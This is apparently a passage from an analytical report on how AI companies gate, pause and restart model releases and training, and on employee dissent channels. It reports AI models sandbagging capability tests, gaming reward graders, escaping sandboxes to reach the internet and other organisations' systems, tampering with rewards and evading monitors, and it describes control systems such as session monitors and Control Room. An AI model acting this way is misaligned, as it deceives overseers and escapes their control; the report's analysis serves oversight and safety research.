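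This looks uncomfortably like the history of the shuttle's O-rings, except that OpenAI measures and publishes the decline. But publishing the decline does not stop a release unless someone decides beforehand how much decline is acceptable.

GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released outside the company that had reached the High level for speeding up AI research. OpenAI had tested, among other things, whether the model could find out why research experiments had failed and train a small language model in less time. Mowshowitz praises the company for admitting the result but doubts that its precautions would be enough if they were really needed. OpenAI's system card describes how such a model could alter test results or give researchers misleading accounts of experiments, and so weaken the safety of later models. Leaving obstacles out of reports, a small fault in an office assistant,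 is much closer to this danger in a model that helps to build and test its successor.

Outside testers disagreed about how dangerous the model was. Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found gains in some areas and losses in others. On OpenAI's own High-level tests of biological knowledge, the model did slightly worse than its predecessor. Mowshowitz suspects the model recognised that it was being tested and did worse than it could have. He offers this only as the best fit to the data, and there are more ordinary explanations, such as differences between the tests. But OpenAI had already said that it would probably miss covert sandbagging by GPT-6 Astra, so it cannot easily dismiss the possibility for a successor that is better at recognising tests. OpenAI rated the model High for biology rather than Critical on this conflicting evidence.

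OpenAI gave paying customers and developers access to GPT-6.2 Astra on launch day. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* objects that OpenAI was now openly selling hacking abilities comparable to those it had restricted to vetted security teams two weeks earlier. The objection is only partly right, because although the general version may be as capable underneath, it refuses much more, and OpenAI planned to give the version with fewer refusals only to a separately approved group. The safety of the wider release therefore depended heavily on users not getting around these refusals. OpenAI had found that the new models were easier to jailbreak than earlier ones and had adjusted how they refuse high-risk requests. According to Mowshowitz, this only partly made up for the weaker resistance.

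### Decisions that stay out of sight

These cases don't show how often AI companies refuse to release a model. A company may announce a refusal because customers were expecting the model, or because the news makes it look responsible. It has little reason to announce that it abandoned a model the public didn't know about after a bad test, or that its chief executive overruled an adviser and nothing went wrong. Companies may therefore refuse releases and override objections more often than these cases suggest.

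Leaks make release decisions look worse than they usually are. The reports about Bard and GPT-4o exist because some employees were unhappy enough to talk to journalists, and employees who thought a review had gone well had no reason to do so. Company announcements have the opposite bias, but the two do not cancel out, because leaks and announcements cover different decisions and leave out different facts about each one.

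The Bing test was small, but it is valuable evidence because a former employee and the company eventually agreed that Microsoft had bypassed the joint board. It shows that a board responsible for approving a release may learn of it only afterwards. There is good evidence that OpenAI stopped a launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns, but almost none about how the argument went. OpenAI could supply much of the missing information without revealing how it builds its models. It could list every model that reached a release gate, with the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, the name of the person who decided, and the test scores that would have changed the decision.

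## Case reports of changes, pauses and restarts

A list of models that reached a release gate would leave out many decisions, because changes to a model already in use may not go through a gate. Developers also stop work on unreleased models and later restart it, often under rules they wrote during the pause.

### How a small change gets past a gate

Most release gates are for new models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers a minor update only if it is unexpectedly capable, and then only for severe harm, so it normally won't cover an update that makes a chatbot friendlier. Somebody also has to suspect that an update matters before sending it for review, and the person who made it probably thinks it is minor.

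The size of a change doesn't reliably predict its effect. An engineer can add a line to a system prompt in a minute, but that line then becomes part of every conversation. Because the change requires no training, the engineer can release it without the long tests that normally follow a training run.

The published frameworks are less clear about who may approve a small change than about who may release a model. OpenAI's chief executive has the final say on new models but can hardly review every prompt edit, so someone much lower down presumably decides. Software companies usually use code review for small changes, where a second engineer must approve a change before it goes live. This catches many ordinary bugs, but the second engineer is no better than the first at predicting a model's behavior from the text of a change.

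### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the update came to be released.

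OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each one, staff tested many small adjustments separately and then combined them into one model. This time they added a training reward for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, changed the model's memory, and included more recent data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

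Staff then put the combined model through automated tests, hands-on sessions with experts, safety tests and a trial with a small number of users. The safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm caused by malicious users. Staff also tested for deception and false statements, but mainly to track progress. No launch test measured sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time.

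The automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the model, but some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn them. A model that has learned to please people will naturally do well on that measure. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely, but it would not have fixed this problem. The testers were the only people in the process looking for something else, but they had no score to weigh against the other results.

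OpenAI noticed the problem quickly. By Sunday, April 27, staff could see from users' reactions that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night they edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday they began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. The episode lasted about five days. The rollback went well because OpenAI had kept a working earlier version and was watching for trouble.

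The Sunday night edit was itself a small, hurried change. If OpenAI had required a week of review for every prompt edit, the sycophantic model would have stayed in use longer. A sensible rule would therefore make it much easier for staff to undo a change than to introduce one.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions or indirect measurements and the user trial looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to explain the known limitations of even minor updates. The first promise was a real change, because it gave testers' unease a formal place in the decision. But OpenAI did not specify how much unease would be enough to block a launch, or who would weigh it. The company's later decisions to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra and release GPT-6.2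 Astra suggest that the rule leaves a lot of room for judgement.

### Three changes to Grok

OpenAI's review missed a problem in a planned update. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, employees in early 2025 could change the chatbot Grok without any review. Grok also answers posts publicly on Musk's social network X, so many people quickly see the effects of a bad edit.

In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said on X that an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation, and that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet fully absorbed xAI's culture. The incident showed that one person could change what Grok told the public about the company's owner, and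 that outsiders noticed the change first.

The next case was worse because xAI had a review process by then. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone edited the prompt for the version of Grok that replies on X. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about other subjects. According to xAI's statement the next day, the edit directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic, broke the company's internal rules and bypassed its code review for prompts. xAI did not name the person.

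xAI announced three controls. It would publish Grok's system prompts on the website GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and set up a team to watch for problems around the clock. The second of these was the most relevant, because the rule requiring a review already existed and someone had been able to ignore it. A review requirement only works as a gate if the software refuses an edit that nobody has approved. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders look for bad edits too, as they had done in February, but only after the edits have gone live.

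At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated some of the code that prepares posts for Grok. The update accidentally restored old instructions, including one telling Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people and another telling it to match the tone of the post it was answering. For about 16 hours, Grok was liable to echo extremist posts. It made antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler before xAI disabled its replies on the afternoon of July 8.

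xAI had called the earlier edits unauthorised, but it did not describe this one that way, and it did not mention in its explanation whether anyone had reviewed the update. A reviewer might have seen nothing wrong, because the offending text was in old code and not in the lines that had changed. The new practice of publishing prompts might not have helped either, since a published prompt may not include everything that other software adds to it. To judge a change like this, a reviewer needs to see the complete text that the model will receive, and preferably the model's answers to it.

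The old instructions may not be the whole explanation. A few days earlier, xAI had added a line to the published prompt telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and it removed that line on July 8. The company reported that it had tested different instructions and identified the old ones as the cause, but outsiders could not repeat the test.

xAI then deleted the old code, reorganised the system around it, and announced more testing before future changes and better ways to see what Grok was doing. It also tested the repair on simulations of the posts and threads from July 8. These controls fit the fault better than those announced in May, because they would catch a harmful change that no employee intended. They also came after the third incident in about five months.

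### Approving changes in advance

Makers of medical devices have a similar problem. A hospital may depend on software that learns from data, and the maker may want to improve it several times a year, but a full government review of every version would take too long. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore lets a maker submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. The FDA reviews both, and the maker can later make the changes described in the plan without applying again. Congress wrote this arrangement into law in December 2022.

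FDA guidance from December 2024 divides a plan for AI software into three parts. The middle column below builds on an example that the agency used in a 2019 discussion paper, while it was still developing the idea. The last column is invented.

| Part of the plan | Alarm software for intensive care | A chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications: which changes the maker intends to make | Fewer false alarms, without missing more emergencies | More recent knowledge, without more agreement with false claims |
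| Modification protocol: how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release, with pass marks set beforehand | Compare the old and new versions on patient recordings not used in training | Compare both versions on conversations in which the user is wrong |
| Impact assessment: benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together | Staff trust the alarm more, but might miss a patient it no longer flags | Answers are more current, but several harmless changes might combine badly |

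In the FDA's example, the maker could release a version with fewer false alarms under the plan. If that version could also predict an emergency 15 minutes ahead, and the maker wanted to advertise this, the software would need a new review because the plan did not cover that new use. A version that failed its tests could not be released under the plan either.

Under the plan, OpenAI would probably have had to review the GPT-4o update's reward for thumbs-up ratings separately, because the reward was new and unlikely to be on a list of changes approved earlier. The impact assessment would also have required someone to think about the combined effect of all the changes. But the plan might not have produced a test for sycophancy, because the people who write a plan can only set pass marks for problems they have thought of.

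An AI developer would find such a plan harder to write than an alarm maker would, because people use a chatbot for almost anything. Alarm software has one purpose, and doctors can agree on what counts as a missed emergency. The developer would also be approving its own plan, since no regulator reviews chatbot updates in this way. It could still adopt the most useful part of the arrangement on its own, by putting any change not described in advance through the full review by default.

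### A model withdrawn from OpenAI's own staff

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic several times stopped work on models they had not yet released to the public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one case. A few staff had been using a model that could work on a single problem for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI paused access to the model after it took unwanted actions that the company's tests had not covered.

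OpenAI disclosed the pause on July 20. Staff had regained limited access several weeks before, so the pause must have started earlier in the year.

Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session, because some problems are visible only across several steps. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user. Staff then recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran it again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity.

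This was a fairly direct test of the repair, but the set was small and, according to a footnote, the model would not necessarily try the same thing twice. Some of the cases rated "low severity" were also troubling. In one, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on the machine, but the command timed out. The damage might have been minor even if it had worked, but a reviewer should treat the command as a near miss and rate it by what it would have done.

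OpenAI's account does not name the person or body that paused the model or decided to bring it back. It is clearer about individual sessions, which the monitor can stop. The user then decides whether the alarm was false and the work can continue. That may be fine for an obvious mistake, but the user is also the one waiting for the result, so it is a weak check on anyone with a deadline.

### After the break-in at Hugging Face

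The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 led to a much larger interruption. OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work in which they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work item by item to decide what could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer.

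On August 18 OpenAI published some of the conditions for resuming. Work that ran model-written code needed stronger isolation, so that a single breach would not give access to the internet or other internal networks. Training and tests with tools needed the new monitoring if the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Before the incident, OpenAI had mainly monitored coding agents and large training runs, and had not covered every run that used tools. Astra had to meet the strictest rules, and a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting to move to the new environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first.

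OpenAI estimated that monitoring used extra computing power equal to about 20 percent of what the monitored models were using, and wrote that the security work had caused great cost and delays. Less expensive conditions than these would probably have been enough if OpenAI had only wanted to look careful.

OpenAI said it would restart the large run only after it had also trained and tested models on a smaller scale, to see how they behaved, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. Ten days later, on August 28, it restarted the run. OpenAI announced this on September 1, saying the new safety and security requirements were in place, but it did not report the results of the smaller-scale training and tests or how much evidence of alignment it had required. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold, possibly because OpenAI had prepared the environment for its most important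 run first.

OpenAI did not name the person who approved the restart. Axios reported that Altman explained the August measures on X, saying the company had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". This is an honest description of a judgement, but without a fixed threshold, staff cannot know when to expect a pause and outsiders cannot tell whether one is overdue.

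Staff did have a fixed rule for a single suspicious job, which was that they should pause it if they could not dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. Fortune (2026) described this pause as automatic, but in OpenAI's own wording, people do it, and they might hesitate to stop an expensive run. Still, the rule requires staff to justify continuing the job rather than pausing it.

### Eleven days in September

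On September 20, 23 days after the large run restarted, an OpenAI model in training reached the internet. This may have happened in a different run, but it showed that the July repairs had not closed every gap. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, based on a news agency report, instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites. OpenAI had disclosed those incidents hours before announcing the pause, which may explain the difference.

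NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to September 2, but OpenAI resumed training on October 1 after an 11-day pause, which points to September 20.

OpenAI promised not to resume training until it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. To find out which safeguards it needed, it set teams of AI agents to attack its own research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. After July, the company had kept a few connections open for services such as logging and identity checks. Bloomberg reported that nearly all of these services had weaknesses that could give a model limited internet access.

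OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its networks, and improved its monitoring and its means of shutting models down. It then resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. In its defence, it reported that the agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model that is good at hacking could exploit a more difficult route, and the next model may find routes that these agents missed.

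After the restart, OpenAI kept its frontier models cut off from the internet during training, and planned to do so until it considered its safeguards good enough. This is better than treating the issue as closed on October 1, because a mistake in the repairs should matter less if the models have no intended internet connection. OpenAI will again decide for itself when to lift the restriction.

NDTV reported that two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems. They announced this on October 22, three weeks after training had resumed, though they may have told OpenAI much earlier. None of the reports suggests that OpenAI needed their agreement to restart, and a reviewer can't block a restart with findings that come out three weeks after it.

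The September pause was OpenAI's second in three months, and the company expected to need more as new problems appeared. In November it automated part of the decision to stop. Its Control Room system gives every research job an identifier, and the software running a model must get permission from Control Room before the model produces any output. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the AI system monitoring a training run can also order a stop itself. If Control Room fails or somebody attacks it, every request is refused until it works again. OpenAI had applied this rule to frontier research and planned to extend it to everything else within days.

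Control Room also requires an approved safety justification for any job in which a model acts as an agent, so a job can't run merely because nobody has objected. xAI needed the same kind of requirement for its prompts in May 2025, when its rules called for a review but an employee could make a change without one. The requirement's effect will depend on who approves the justifications and how often they reject one.

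OpenAI's November 18 document on managing risk cited the training pauses and the postponement of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). The company also told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could delay launches. It had released GPT-6.2 Astra the day before and did not suspend releases in general. By then OpenAI was presenting pauses as a normal part of its work. Exame's account mentions no general standard for ending a pause, so each restart may still depend on conditions that OpenAI sets at the time.

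### Anthropic's training environments

Anthropic stopped smaller parts of its work more often, and described in more detail what had gone wrong. Much of this work involved training environments, the tasks and graders that a model learns from during reinforcement learning. If a task has a flaw that lets a model score well by cheating, the model may learn to cheat elsewhere. Even one flawed task among thousands could therefore affect the finished model.

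Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, begins its account in February, when staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was addressing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that had never mentioned one. It was also adding too many caveats to its answers to collect a reward for honesty. Staff went back to a copy of the model saved before it had learned these habits, discarded three days of training, and changed the environments before continuing. Rolling back during training was far less disruptive than discovering the same habits after release would have been.

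By spring, teams were producing new training environments faster than Anthropic could check them. The company also found that some runs had accidentally trained on a model's chain of thought, which could teach the model to hide its reasoning. In April it froze all changes to its main training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the software and the review process. Staff flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems, including cheating and broken tasks, and kept them out of use until they were fixed. The company also required every repaired environment to pass a new certification before reuse.

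The certification was a real check, but Anthropic admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed the automated monitor's warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. It then tightened the criteria for dismissing a warning. The final decision appears to remain with people, which makes sense because automated monitors do raise false alarms, but a reviewer with a long queue and colleagues waiting will be tempted to treat a real warning as false.

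The second interruption followed three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on July 30, in which its models gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic paused security tests by outside organisations and, more briefly, its own. It also paused its riskier training environments for unreleased models for several weeks.

Each kind of work had its own conditions for resuming:

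- For its own security tests, Anthropic introduced a classifier that blocks an attempt to leave the test environment before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. It also searched records of recent tests for earlier escapes and moved the riskiest tests to stronger sandboxes.
- Outside testers had to commit to a set of practices, including no internet access by default, a check of the sandbox before every test and monitoring that can end a run. Reuters reported on August 31 that these tests had resumed.
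- For training, Anthropic built a similar classifier, modified so that the model would not learn to evade it. Most environments were running again by the end of August. Some were still waiting for a person to review them, and others for a better version of the classifier.

The last arrangement is one of the better restart rules in these cases, because each environment stayed off until staff had checked it. Anthropic could restart the parts it had checked without deciding whether training as a whole was safe, although staff could still be wrong about the parts they approved.

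Anthropic also tested how much the flawed environments mattered. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models could cheat. In simulations, that model attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward and tried to get around monitoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. This comparison strongly supports checking environments before training. It does not show that flawed environments caused the July incidents, because the researchers used a high concentration of bad tasks and every action took place in a simulation. Anthropic suspects only a partial connection.

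Anthropic wrote in a later report on the incidents that its usual audits before release had also not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests aimed directly at the behaviour, such as a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

Neither account names who could stop the training or who approved restarting it. They describe the company as making those decisions, while classifiers stopped individual actions and reviewers approved individual environments. Anthropic planned to work with METR on an independent review of the incidents, but training resumed before that review was finished.

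According to Axios, Anthropic said on August 14 that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Some of its training environments were probably on hold at the time. This was a little awkward but not strictly a contradiction, because the pause covered only certain environments. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) did not appear until September 1, so for about two weeks anyone comparing Anthropic with OpenAI would have thought that only OpenAI had stopped anything.

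### A delay that no incident caused

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Most of the other interruptions followed a problem, but according to Amodei this one did not. He wrote that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard of safety, KTVU reported in *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

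The delay applies to pretraining, the easiest stage to stop. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic is using the time to move dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, monitoring and compliance, and more than 100 other employees will follow. Amodei acknowledges in his notes to the essay that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the delay.

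Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period before staff may use a new frontier model to help develop its successors. Most companies have no check between finishing a model and using it to develop the next one. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days, and attributes the shorter period to commercial pressure. Two weeks is enough to run many tests, but probably too short to learn much about problems that appear only after long use, such as those OpenAI found in its long-horizon model.

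Amodei wrote that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. The company had already fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, but that number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious they were or how many are left. METR agreed in October to evaluate Anthropic's models and safety practices, so an outside organisation may have a view on whether the company is ready. Anthropic will still make the decision, and press reports of the essay mention no measure of how much progress would be enough. If training starts on time in January, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether Anthropic met its higher standard or decided it could not wait longer than six weeks.

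## Dissent channels and what employees report

If Anthropic starts training its next model in January before it is ready, outsiders may not notice, but some of its employees probably will. An employee whose manager doesn't share the worry may need a dissent channel, which is a formal route for objecting to a decision. To be useful in a go or no-go decision, the channel should guarantee four things:

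1. The objection reaches the deciding authority before the decision.
2. The objector gets an answer with reasons.
3. The company does not punish the objector.
4. There is a route past the deciding authority, whose judgement may be the problem.

NASA's dissent procedure, with its written decisions and appeals, provides most of this. The AI companies' published policies are less complete.

### OpenAI's reporting policy

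OpenAI (2026) publishes its *Raising Concerns Policy*, last revised on January 12, 2026. The policy separates misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, from AI safety concerns. A safety concern is any good-faith worry that a product could harm customers or society, including worries about a breach of the Preparedness Framework or a gap in the launch process. An engineer who thinks the tests for a new model are too easy could therefore raise this under the policy.

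OpenAI wants an engineer with a concern to raise it in ordinary discussions first. If that fails, the engineer can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports and lets the team reply without learning who sent them. Compliance consults subject experts. It may conclude that the right people are already dealing with the matter, or pass it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

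OpenAI does not consider Compliance's review of an objection a formal investigation. Compliance checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information, not whether the decision was correct. This limit is understandable, since compliance officers can't judge whether a model is safe. But a launch does not have to wait for the review. If Compliance thinks the decision-makers already know enough, the objection may go no further.

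Under the policy, OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. The policy lists no such deadlines for safety concerns, and 30 days would often be too slow for them. OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release 25 days after its first warning about the model's hacking ability. OpenAI tells anonymous objectors when the review is over but does not promise to explain the result. It also asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether it was well reasoned and properly debated, because "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is true, but a hesitant engineer could take it as advice to drop the matter.

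OpenAI's policy is firmer about protection, forbidding dismissal, demotion and subtler punishments such as repeatedly isolating someone who spoke up. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive policy of any leading AI developer. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, had discussed an earlier version with OpenAI and judged that the revision at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations. But it warns that a company's promise may not be enforceable in court, because most American technology companies reserve the right to dismiss staff at will. It also found that the policy gives objectors who disagree with the outcome no appeal and no direct route to the board committee.

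OpenAI's policy lets staff report to a government authority at any time without telling the company. They have much less freedom to speak publicly, because confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures (OpenAI, 2026). An engineer could therefore say publicly that an upcoming model is frightening, but might break the agreement by explaining why.

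### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic listed three channels for its staff in July 2026: an emergency system for harmful uses of its products, a forum for general concerns, and an anonymous channel for suspected violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy. It has published the rules for the anonymous channel. AIWI points out that these rules do not cover other misconduct or breaches of law, which Anthropic handles under policies that were not public.

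Reports of violations normally go directly to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who decide on releases. Reports about the officer go to a board member. The main limitation is that the anonymous channel is only for violations. The Responsible Scaling Policy leaves so much to judgement that an employee could think a release follows the rules but is still a mistake, and that employee would have to use the general forum.

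Google DeepMind and xAI described their channels in answers to a questionnaire that the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, published in November 2025. Google DeepMind said that it acknowledges a report within 7 days and gives a final outcome within 90, that staff may go to regulators if it misses a deadline, and that its channel covers safety concerns even when no rule has been broken. Outsiders can read Google's code of conduct but not the internal policies behind these answers.

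xAI's reporting policy covered only violations of law. Staff could report to a manager, the legal department, human resources or an authority, but the company did not list its board among the recipients. An employee worried about a change to Grok's prompt would have had to argue that the change was illegal. A California law imposed new duties in January 2026, so xAI may have improved the policy since then.

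Meta was not among the companies in that questionnaire. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) considers Meta's policy reasonable but undermined by the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement, a contract in which someone promises not to criticise the company. The index also notes that outsiders can't tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' consent. An employee there may have a good channel for raising an objection but not know who needs to hear it.

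| | Is the policy public? | Does the objection reach the decider in time? | Is there a reasoned answer? | Protection | Route past the decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Possibly, but a launch need not wait | No promise of reasons | Ban on retaliation, anonymous line | Authorities; board committee if Compliance passes it on |
| Anthropic | For violations of the scaling policy | Reports go to one of two deciders | Unclear | Ban on retaliation, anonymous channel | Board member, for complaints about the officer |
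| Google DeepMind | Code of conduct only | Unclear | Outcome within 90 days, by its own account | Ban on retaliation, anonymous reports | Board and authorities, by its own account |
| Meta | No | Unclear | Unclear | Doubtful, given the enforced agreement | Unclear |
| xAI (2025) | No | Unclear | No deadlines | Anonymous reports, few details | Authorities |

Companies' answers may overstate how well their policies protect whistleblowers. The Future of Life Institute asked whether each policy protected people who went to outsiders such as regulators, accredited journalists or civil-society groups. OpenAI chose "full" protection, but added a note that its policy specifically protects reports to government agencies. Someone who read the answer without the note would have thought that the policy also protected staff who talked to journalists.

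### What the law protects

An employee who doesn't trust the company's promises may have legal protection under California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2, 2026. Members of both parties in the US Congress introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Congress had not enacted it when AIWI wrote in January 2026, and it does not appear to have passed since. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

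| | Whom it protects | Which disclosures | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | California's attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem |
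| EU directive (in force) | Employees, former employees, applicants, contractors, suppliers and others | Breaches of the AI Act | The company's own channel or a competent authority; the public in limited cases |
| Federal bill (proposed) | Employees and independent contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI, security lapses, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Superiors, regulators or Congress |

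SB 53 protects only some employees who report dangers. A member of OpenAI's safety team would presumably qualify, but an engineer who noticed a dangerous fault in another team's product might not. The danger must also be catastrophic, which the act defines as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of law to the authorities, but releasing a badly tested model may not break any law.

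Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. AIWI lists the main duties: monthly updates to the person who made the report, quarterly reports to officers and directors, an annual notice to staff of their rights, and a separate process for complaints about senior leaders. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy did not explicitly commit to these duties, though the company must follow the law anyway. The monthly updates come closer to a reasoned answer than anything in OpenAI's policy, but a company can launch a model before the next one is due.

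The EU directive covers many more people and, unusually, sometimes protects those who go to the press. OpenAI's policy summarises the conditions in an appendix for European staff. Staff may speak publicly if they reported a breach and nobody took appropriate action in time, if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger, or if going to an authority would probably lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. It is less clear how much the directive would help someone working in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

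An American who follows the company's advice and reports internally first may lose some protection. AIWI cites a Supreme Court ruling that the Dodd-Frank Act, the main federal law for people who report securities violations, protects them from retaliation only if they report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), not just inside their company. The federal bill would reduce this problem for AI by protecting internal reports too.

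### How often whistleblowers suffer for it

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined 30 well-known whistleblowers in other industries between 1978 and 2020. They drew the cases at random from two public lists and spent 90 to 180 minutes researching each. They found that 57 to 67 percent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation and 43 to 57 percent suffered damage to their careers. The ranges reflect unclear records in some cases. Half made their first report inside the organisation, but more than 80 percent had gone outside it by their last report.

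These percentages do not measure an AI engineer's chance of being punished. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their lists contain only successful and famous cases. Retaliation probably makes a case more famous, which would make the percentages too high. But the lists would leave out anyone who was dismissed early and kept quiet, which would make the percentages too low. With only 30 people, the estimates would be rough even if the sample were representative.

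According to AIWI, people who reported internally account for more than 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, and AIWI suggests that reporting internally may increase the risk. The figure alone doesn't show this, because if about 90 percent of all whistleblowers start internally, they would make up about 90 percent of the victims even if internal reports were no riskier than external ones. According to AIWI's *AI Companies*, the SEC reported in 2021 that three-quarters of its whistleblower award recipients had first tried to solve the problem inside their organisation. That share is below 90 percent, but it covers only award recipients, so the comparison is weak evidence that internal reporting is riskier.

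### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn

Until 2024, OpenAI's former employees had a strong financial reason to keep quiet. That May, Vox reported that the company's exit agreements forbade them to criticise it for life. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems* recounts that anyone who refused to sign could lose all the company shares they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would not take back anyone's shares and released most former employees from the clause. In its 2025 answers to the Future of Life Institute, it said it no longer used such clauses except where both sides agreed not to criticise each other.

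In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements could have penalised staff for raising concerns with federal regulators. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reports that they accused the company of violating federal law by making workers give up their right to whistleblower awards.

The OpenAI contracts are some of the best evidence about dissent at an AI company because other people could read them, whereas a former employee's memory of an argument is much harder to check. Few former employees criticised OpenAI publicly before 2024, and the contracts affect how to interpret that. Some of those who stayed silent may have been content, but others may have been protecting their shares.

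In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat reproduced. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.

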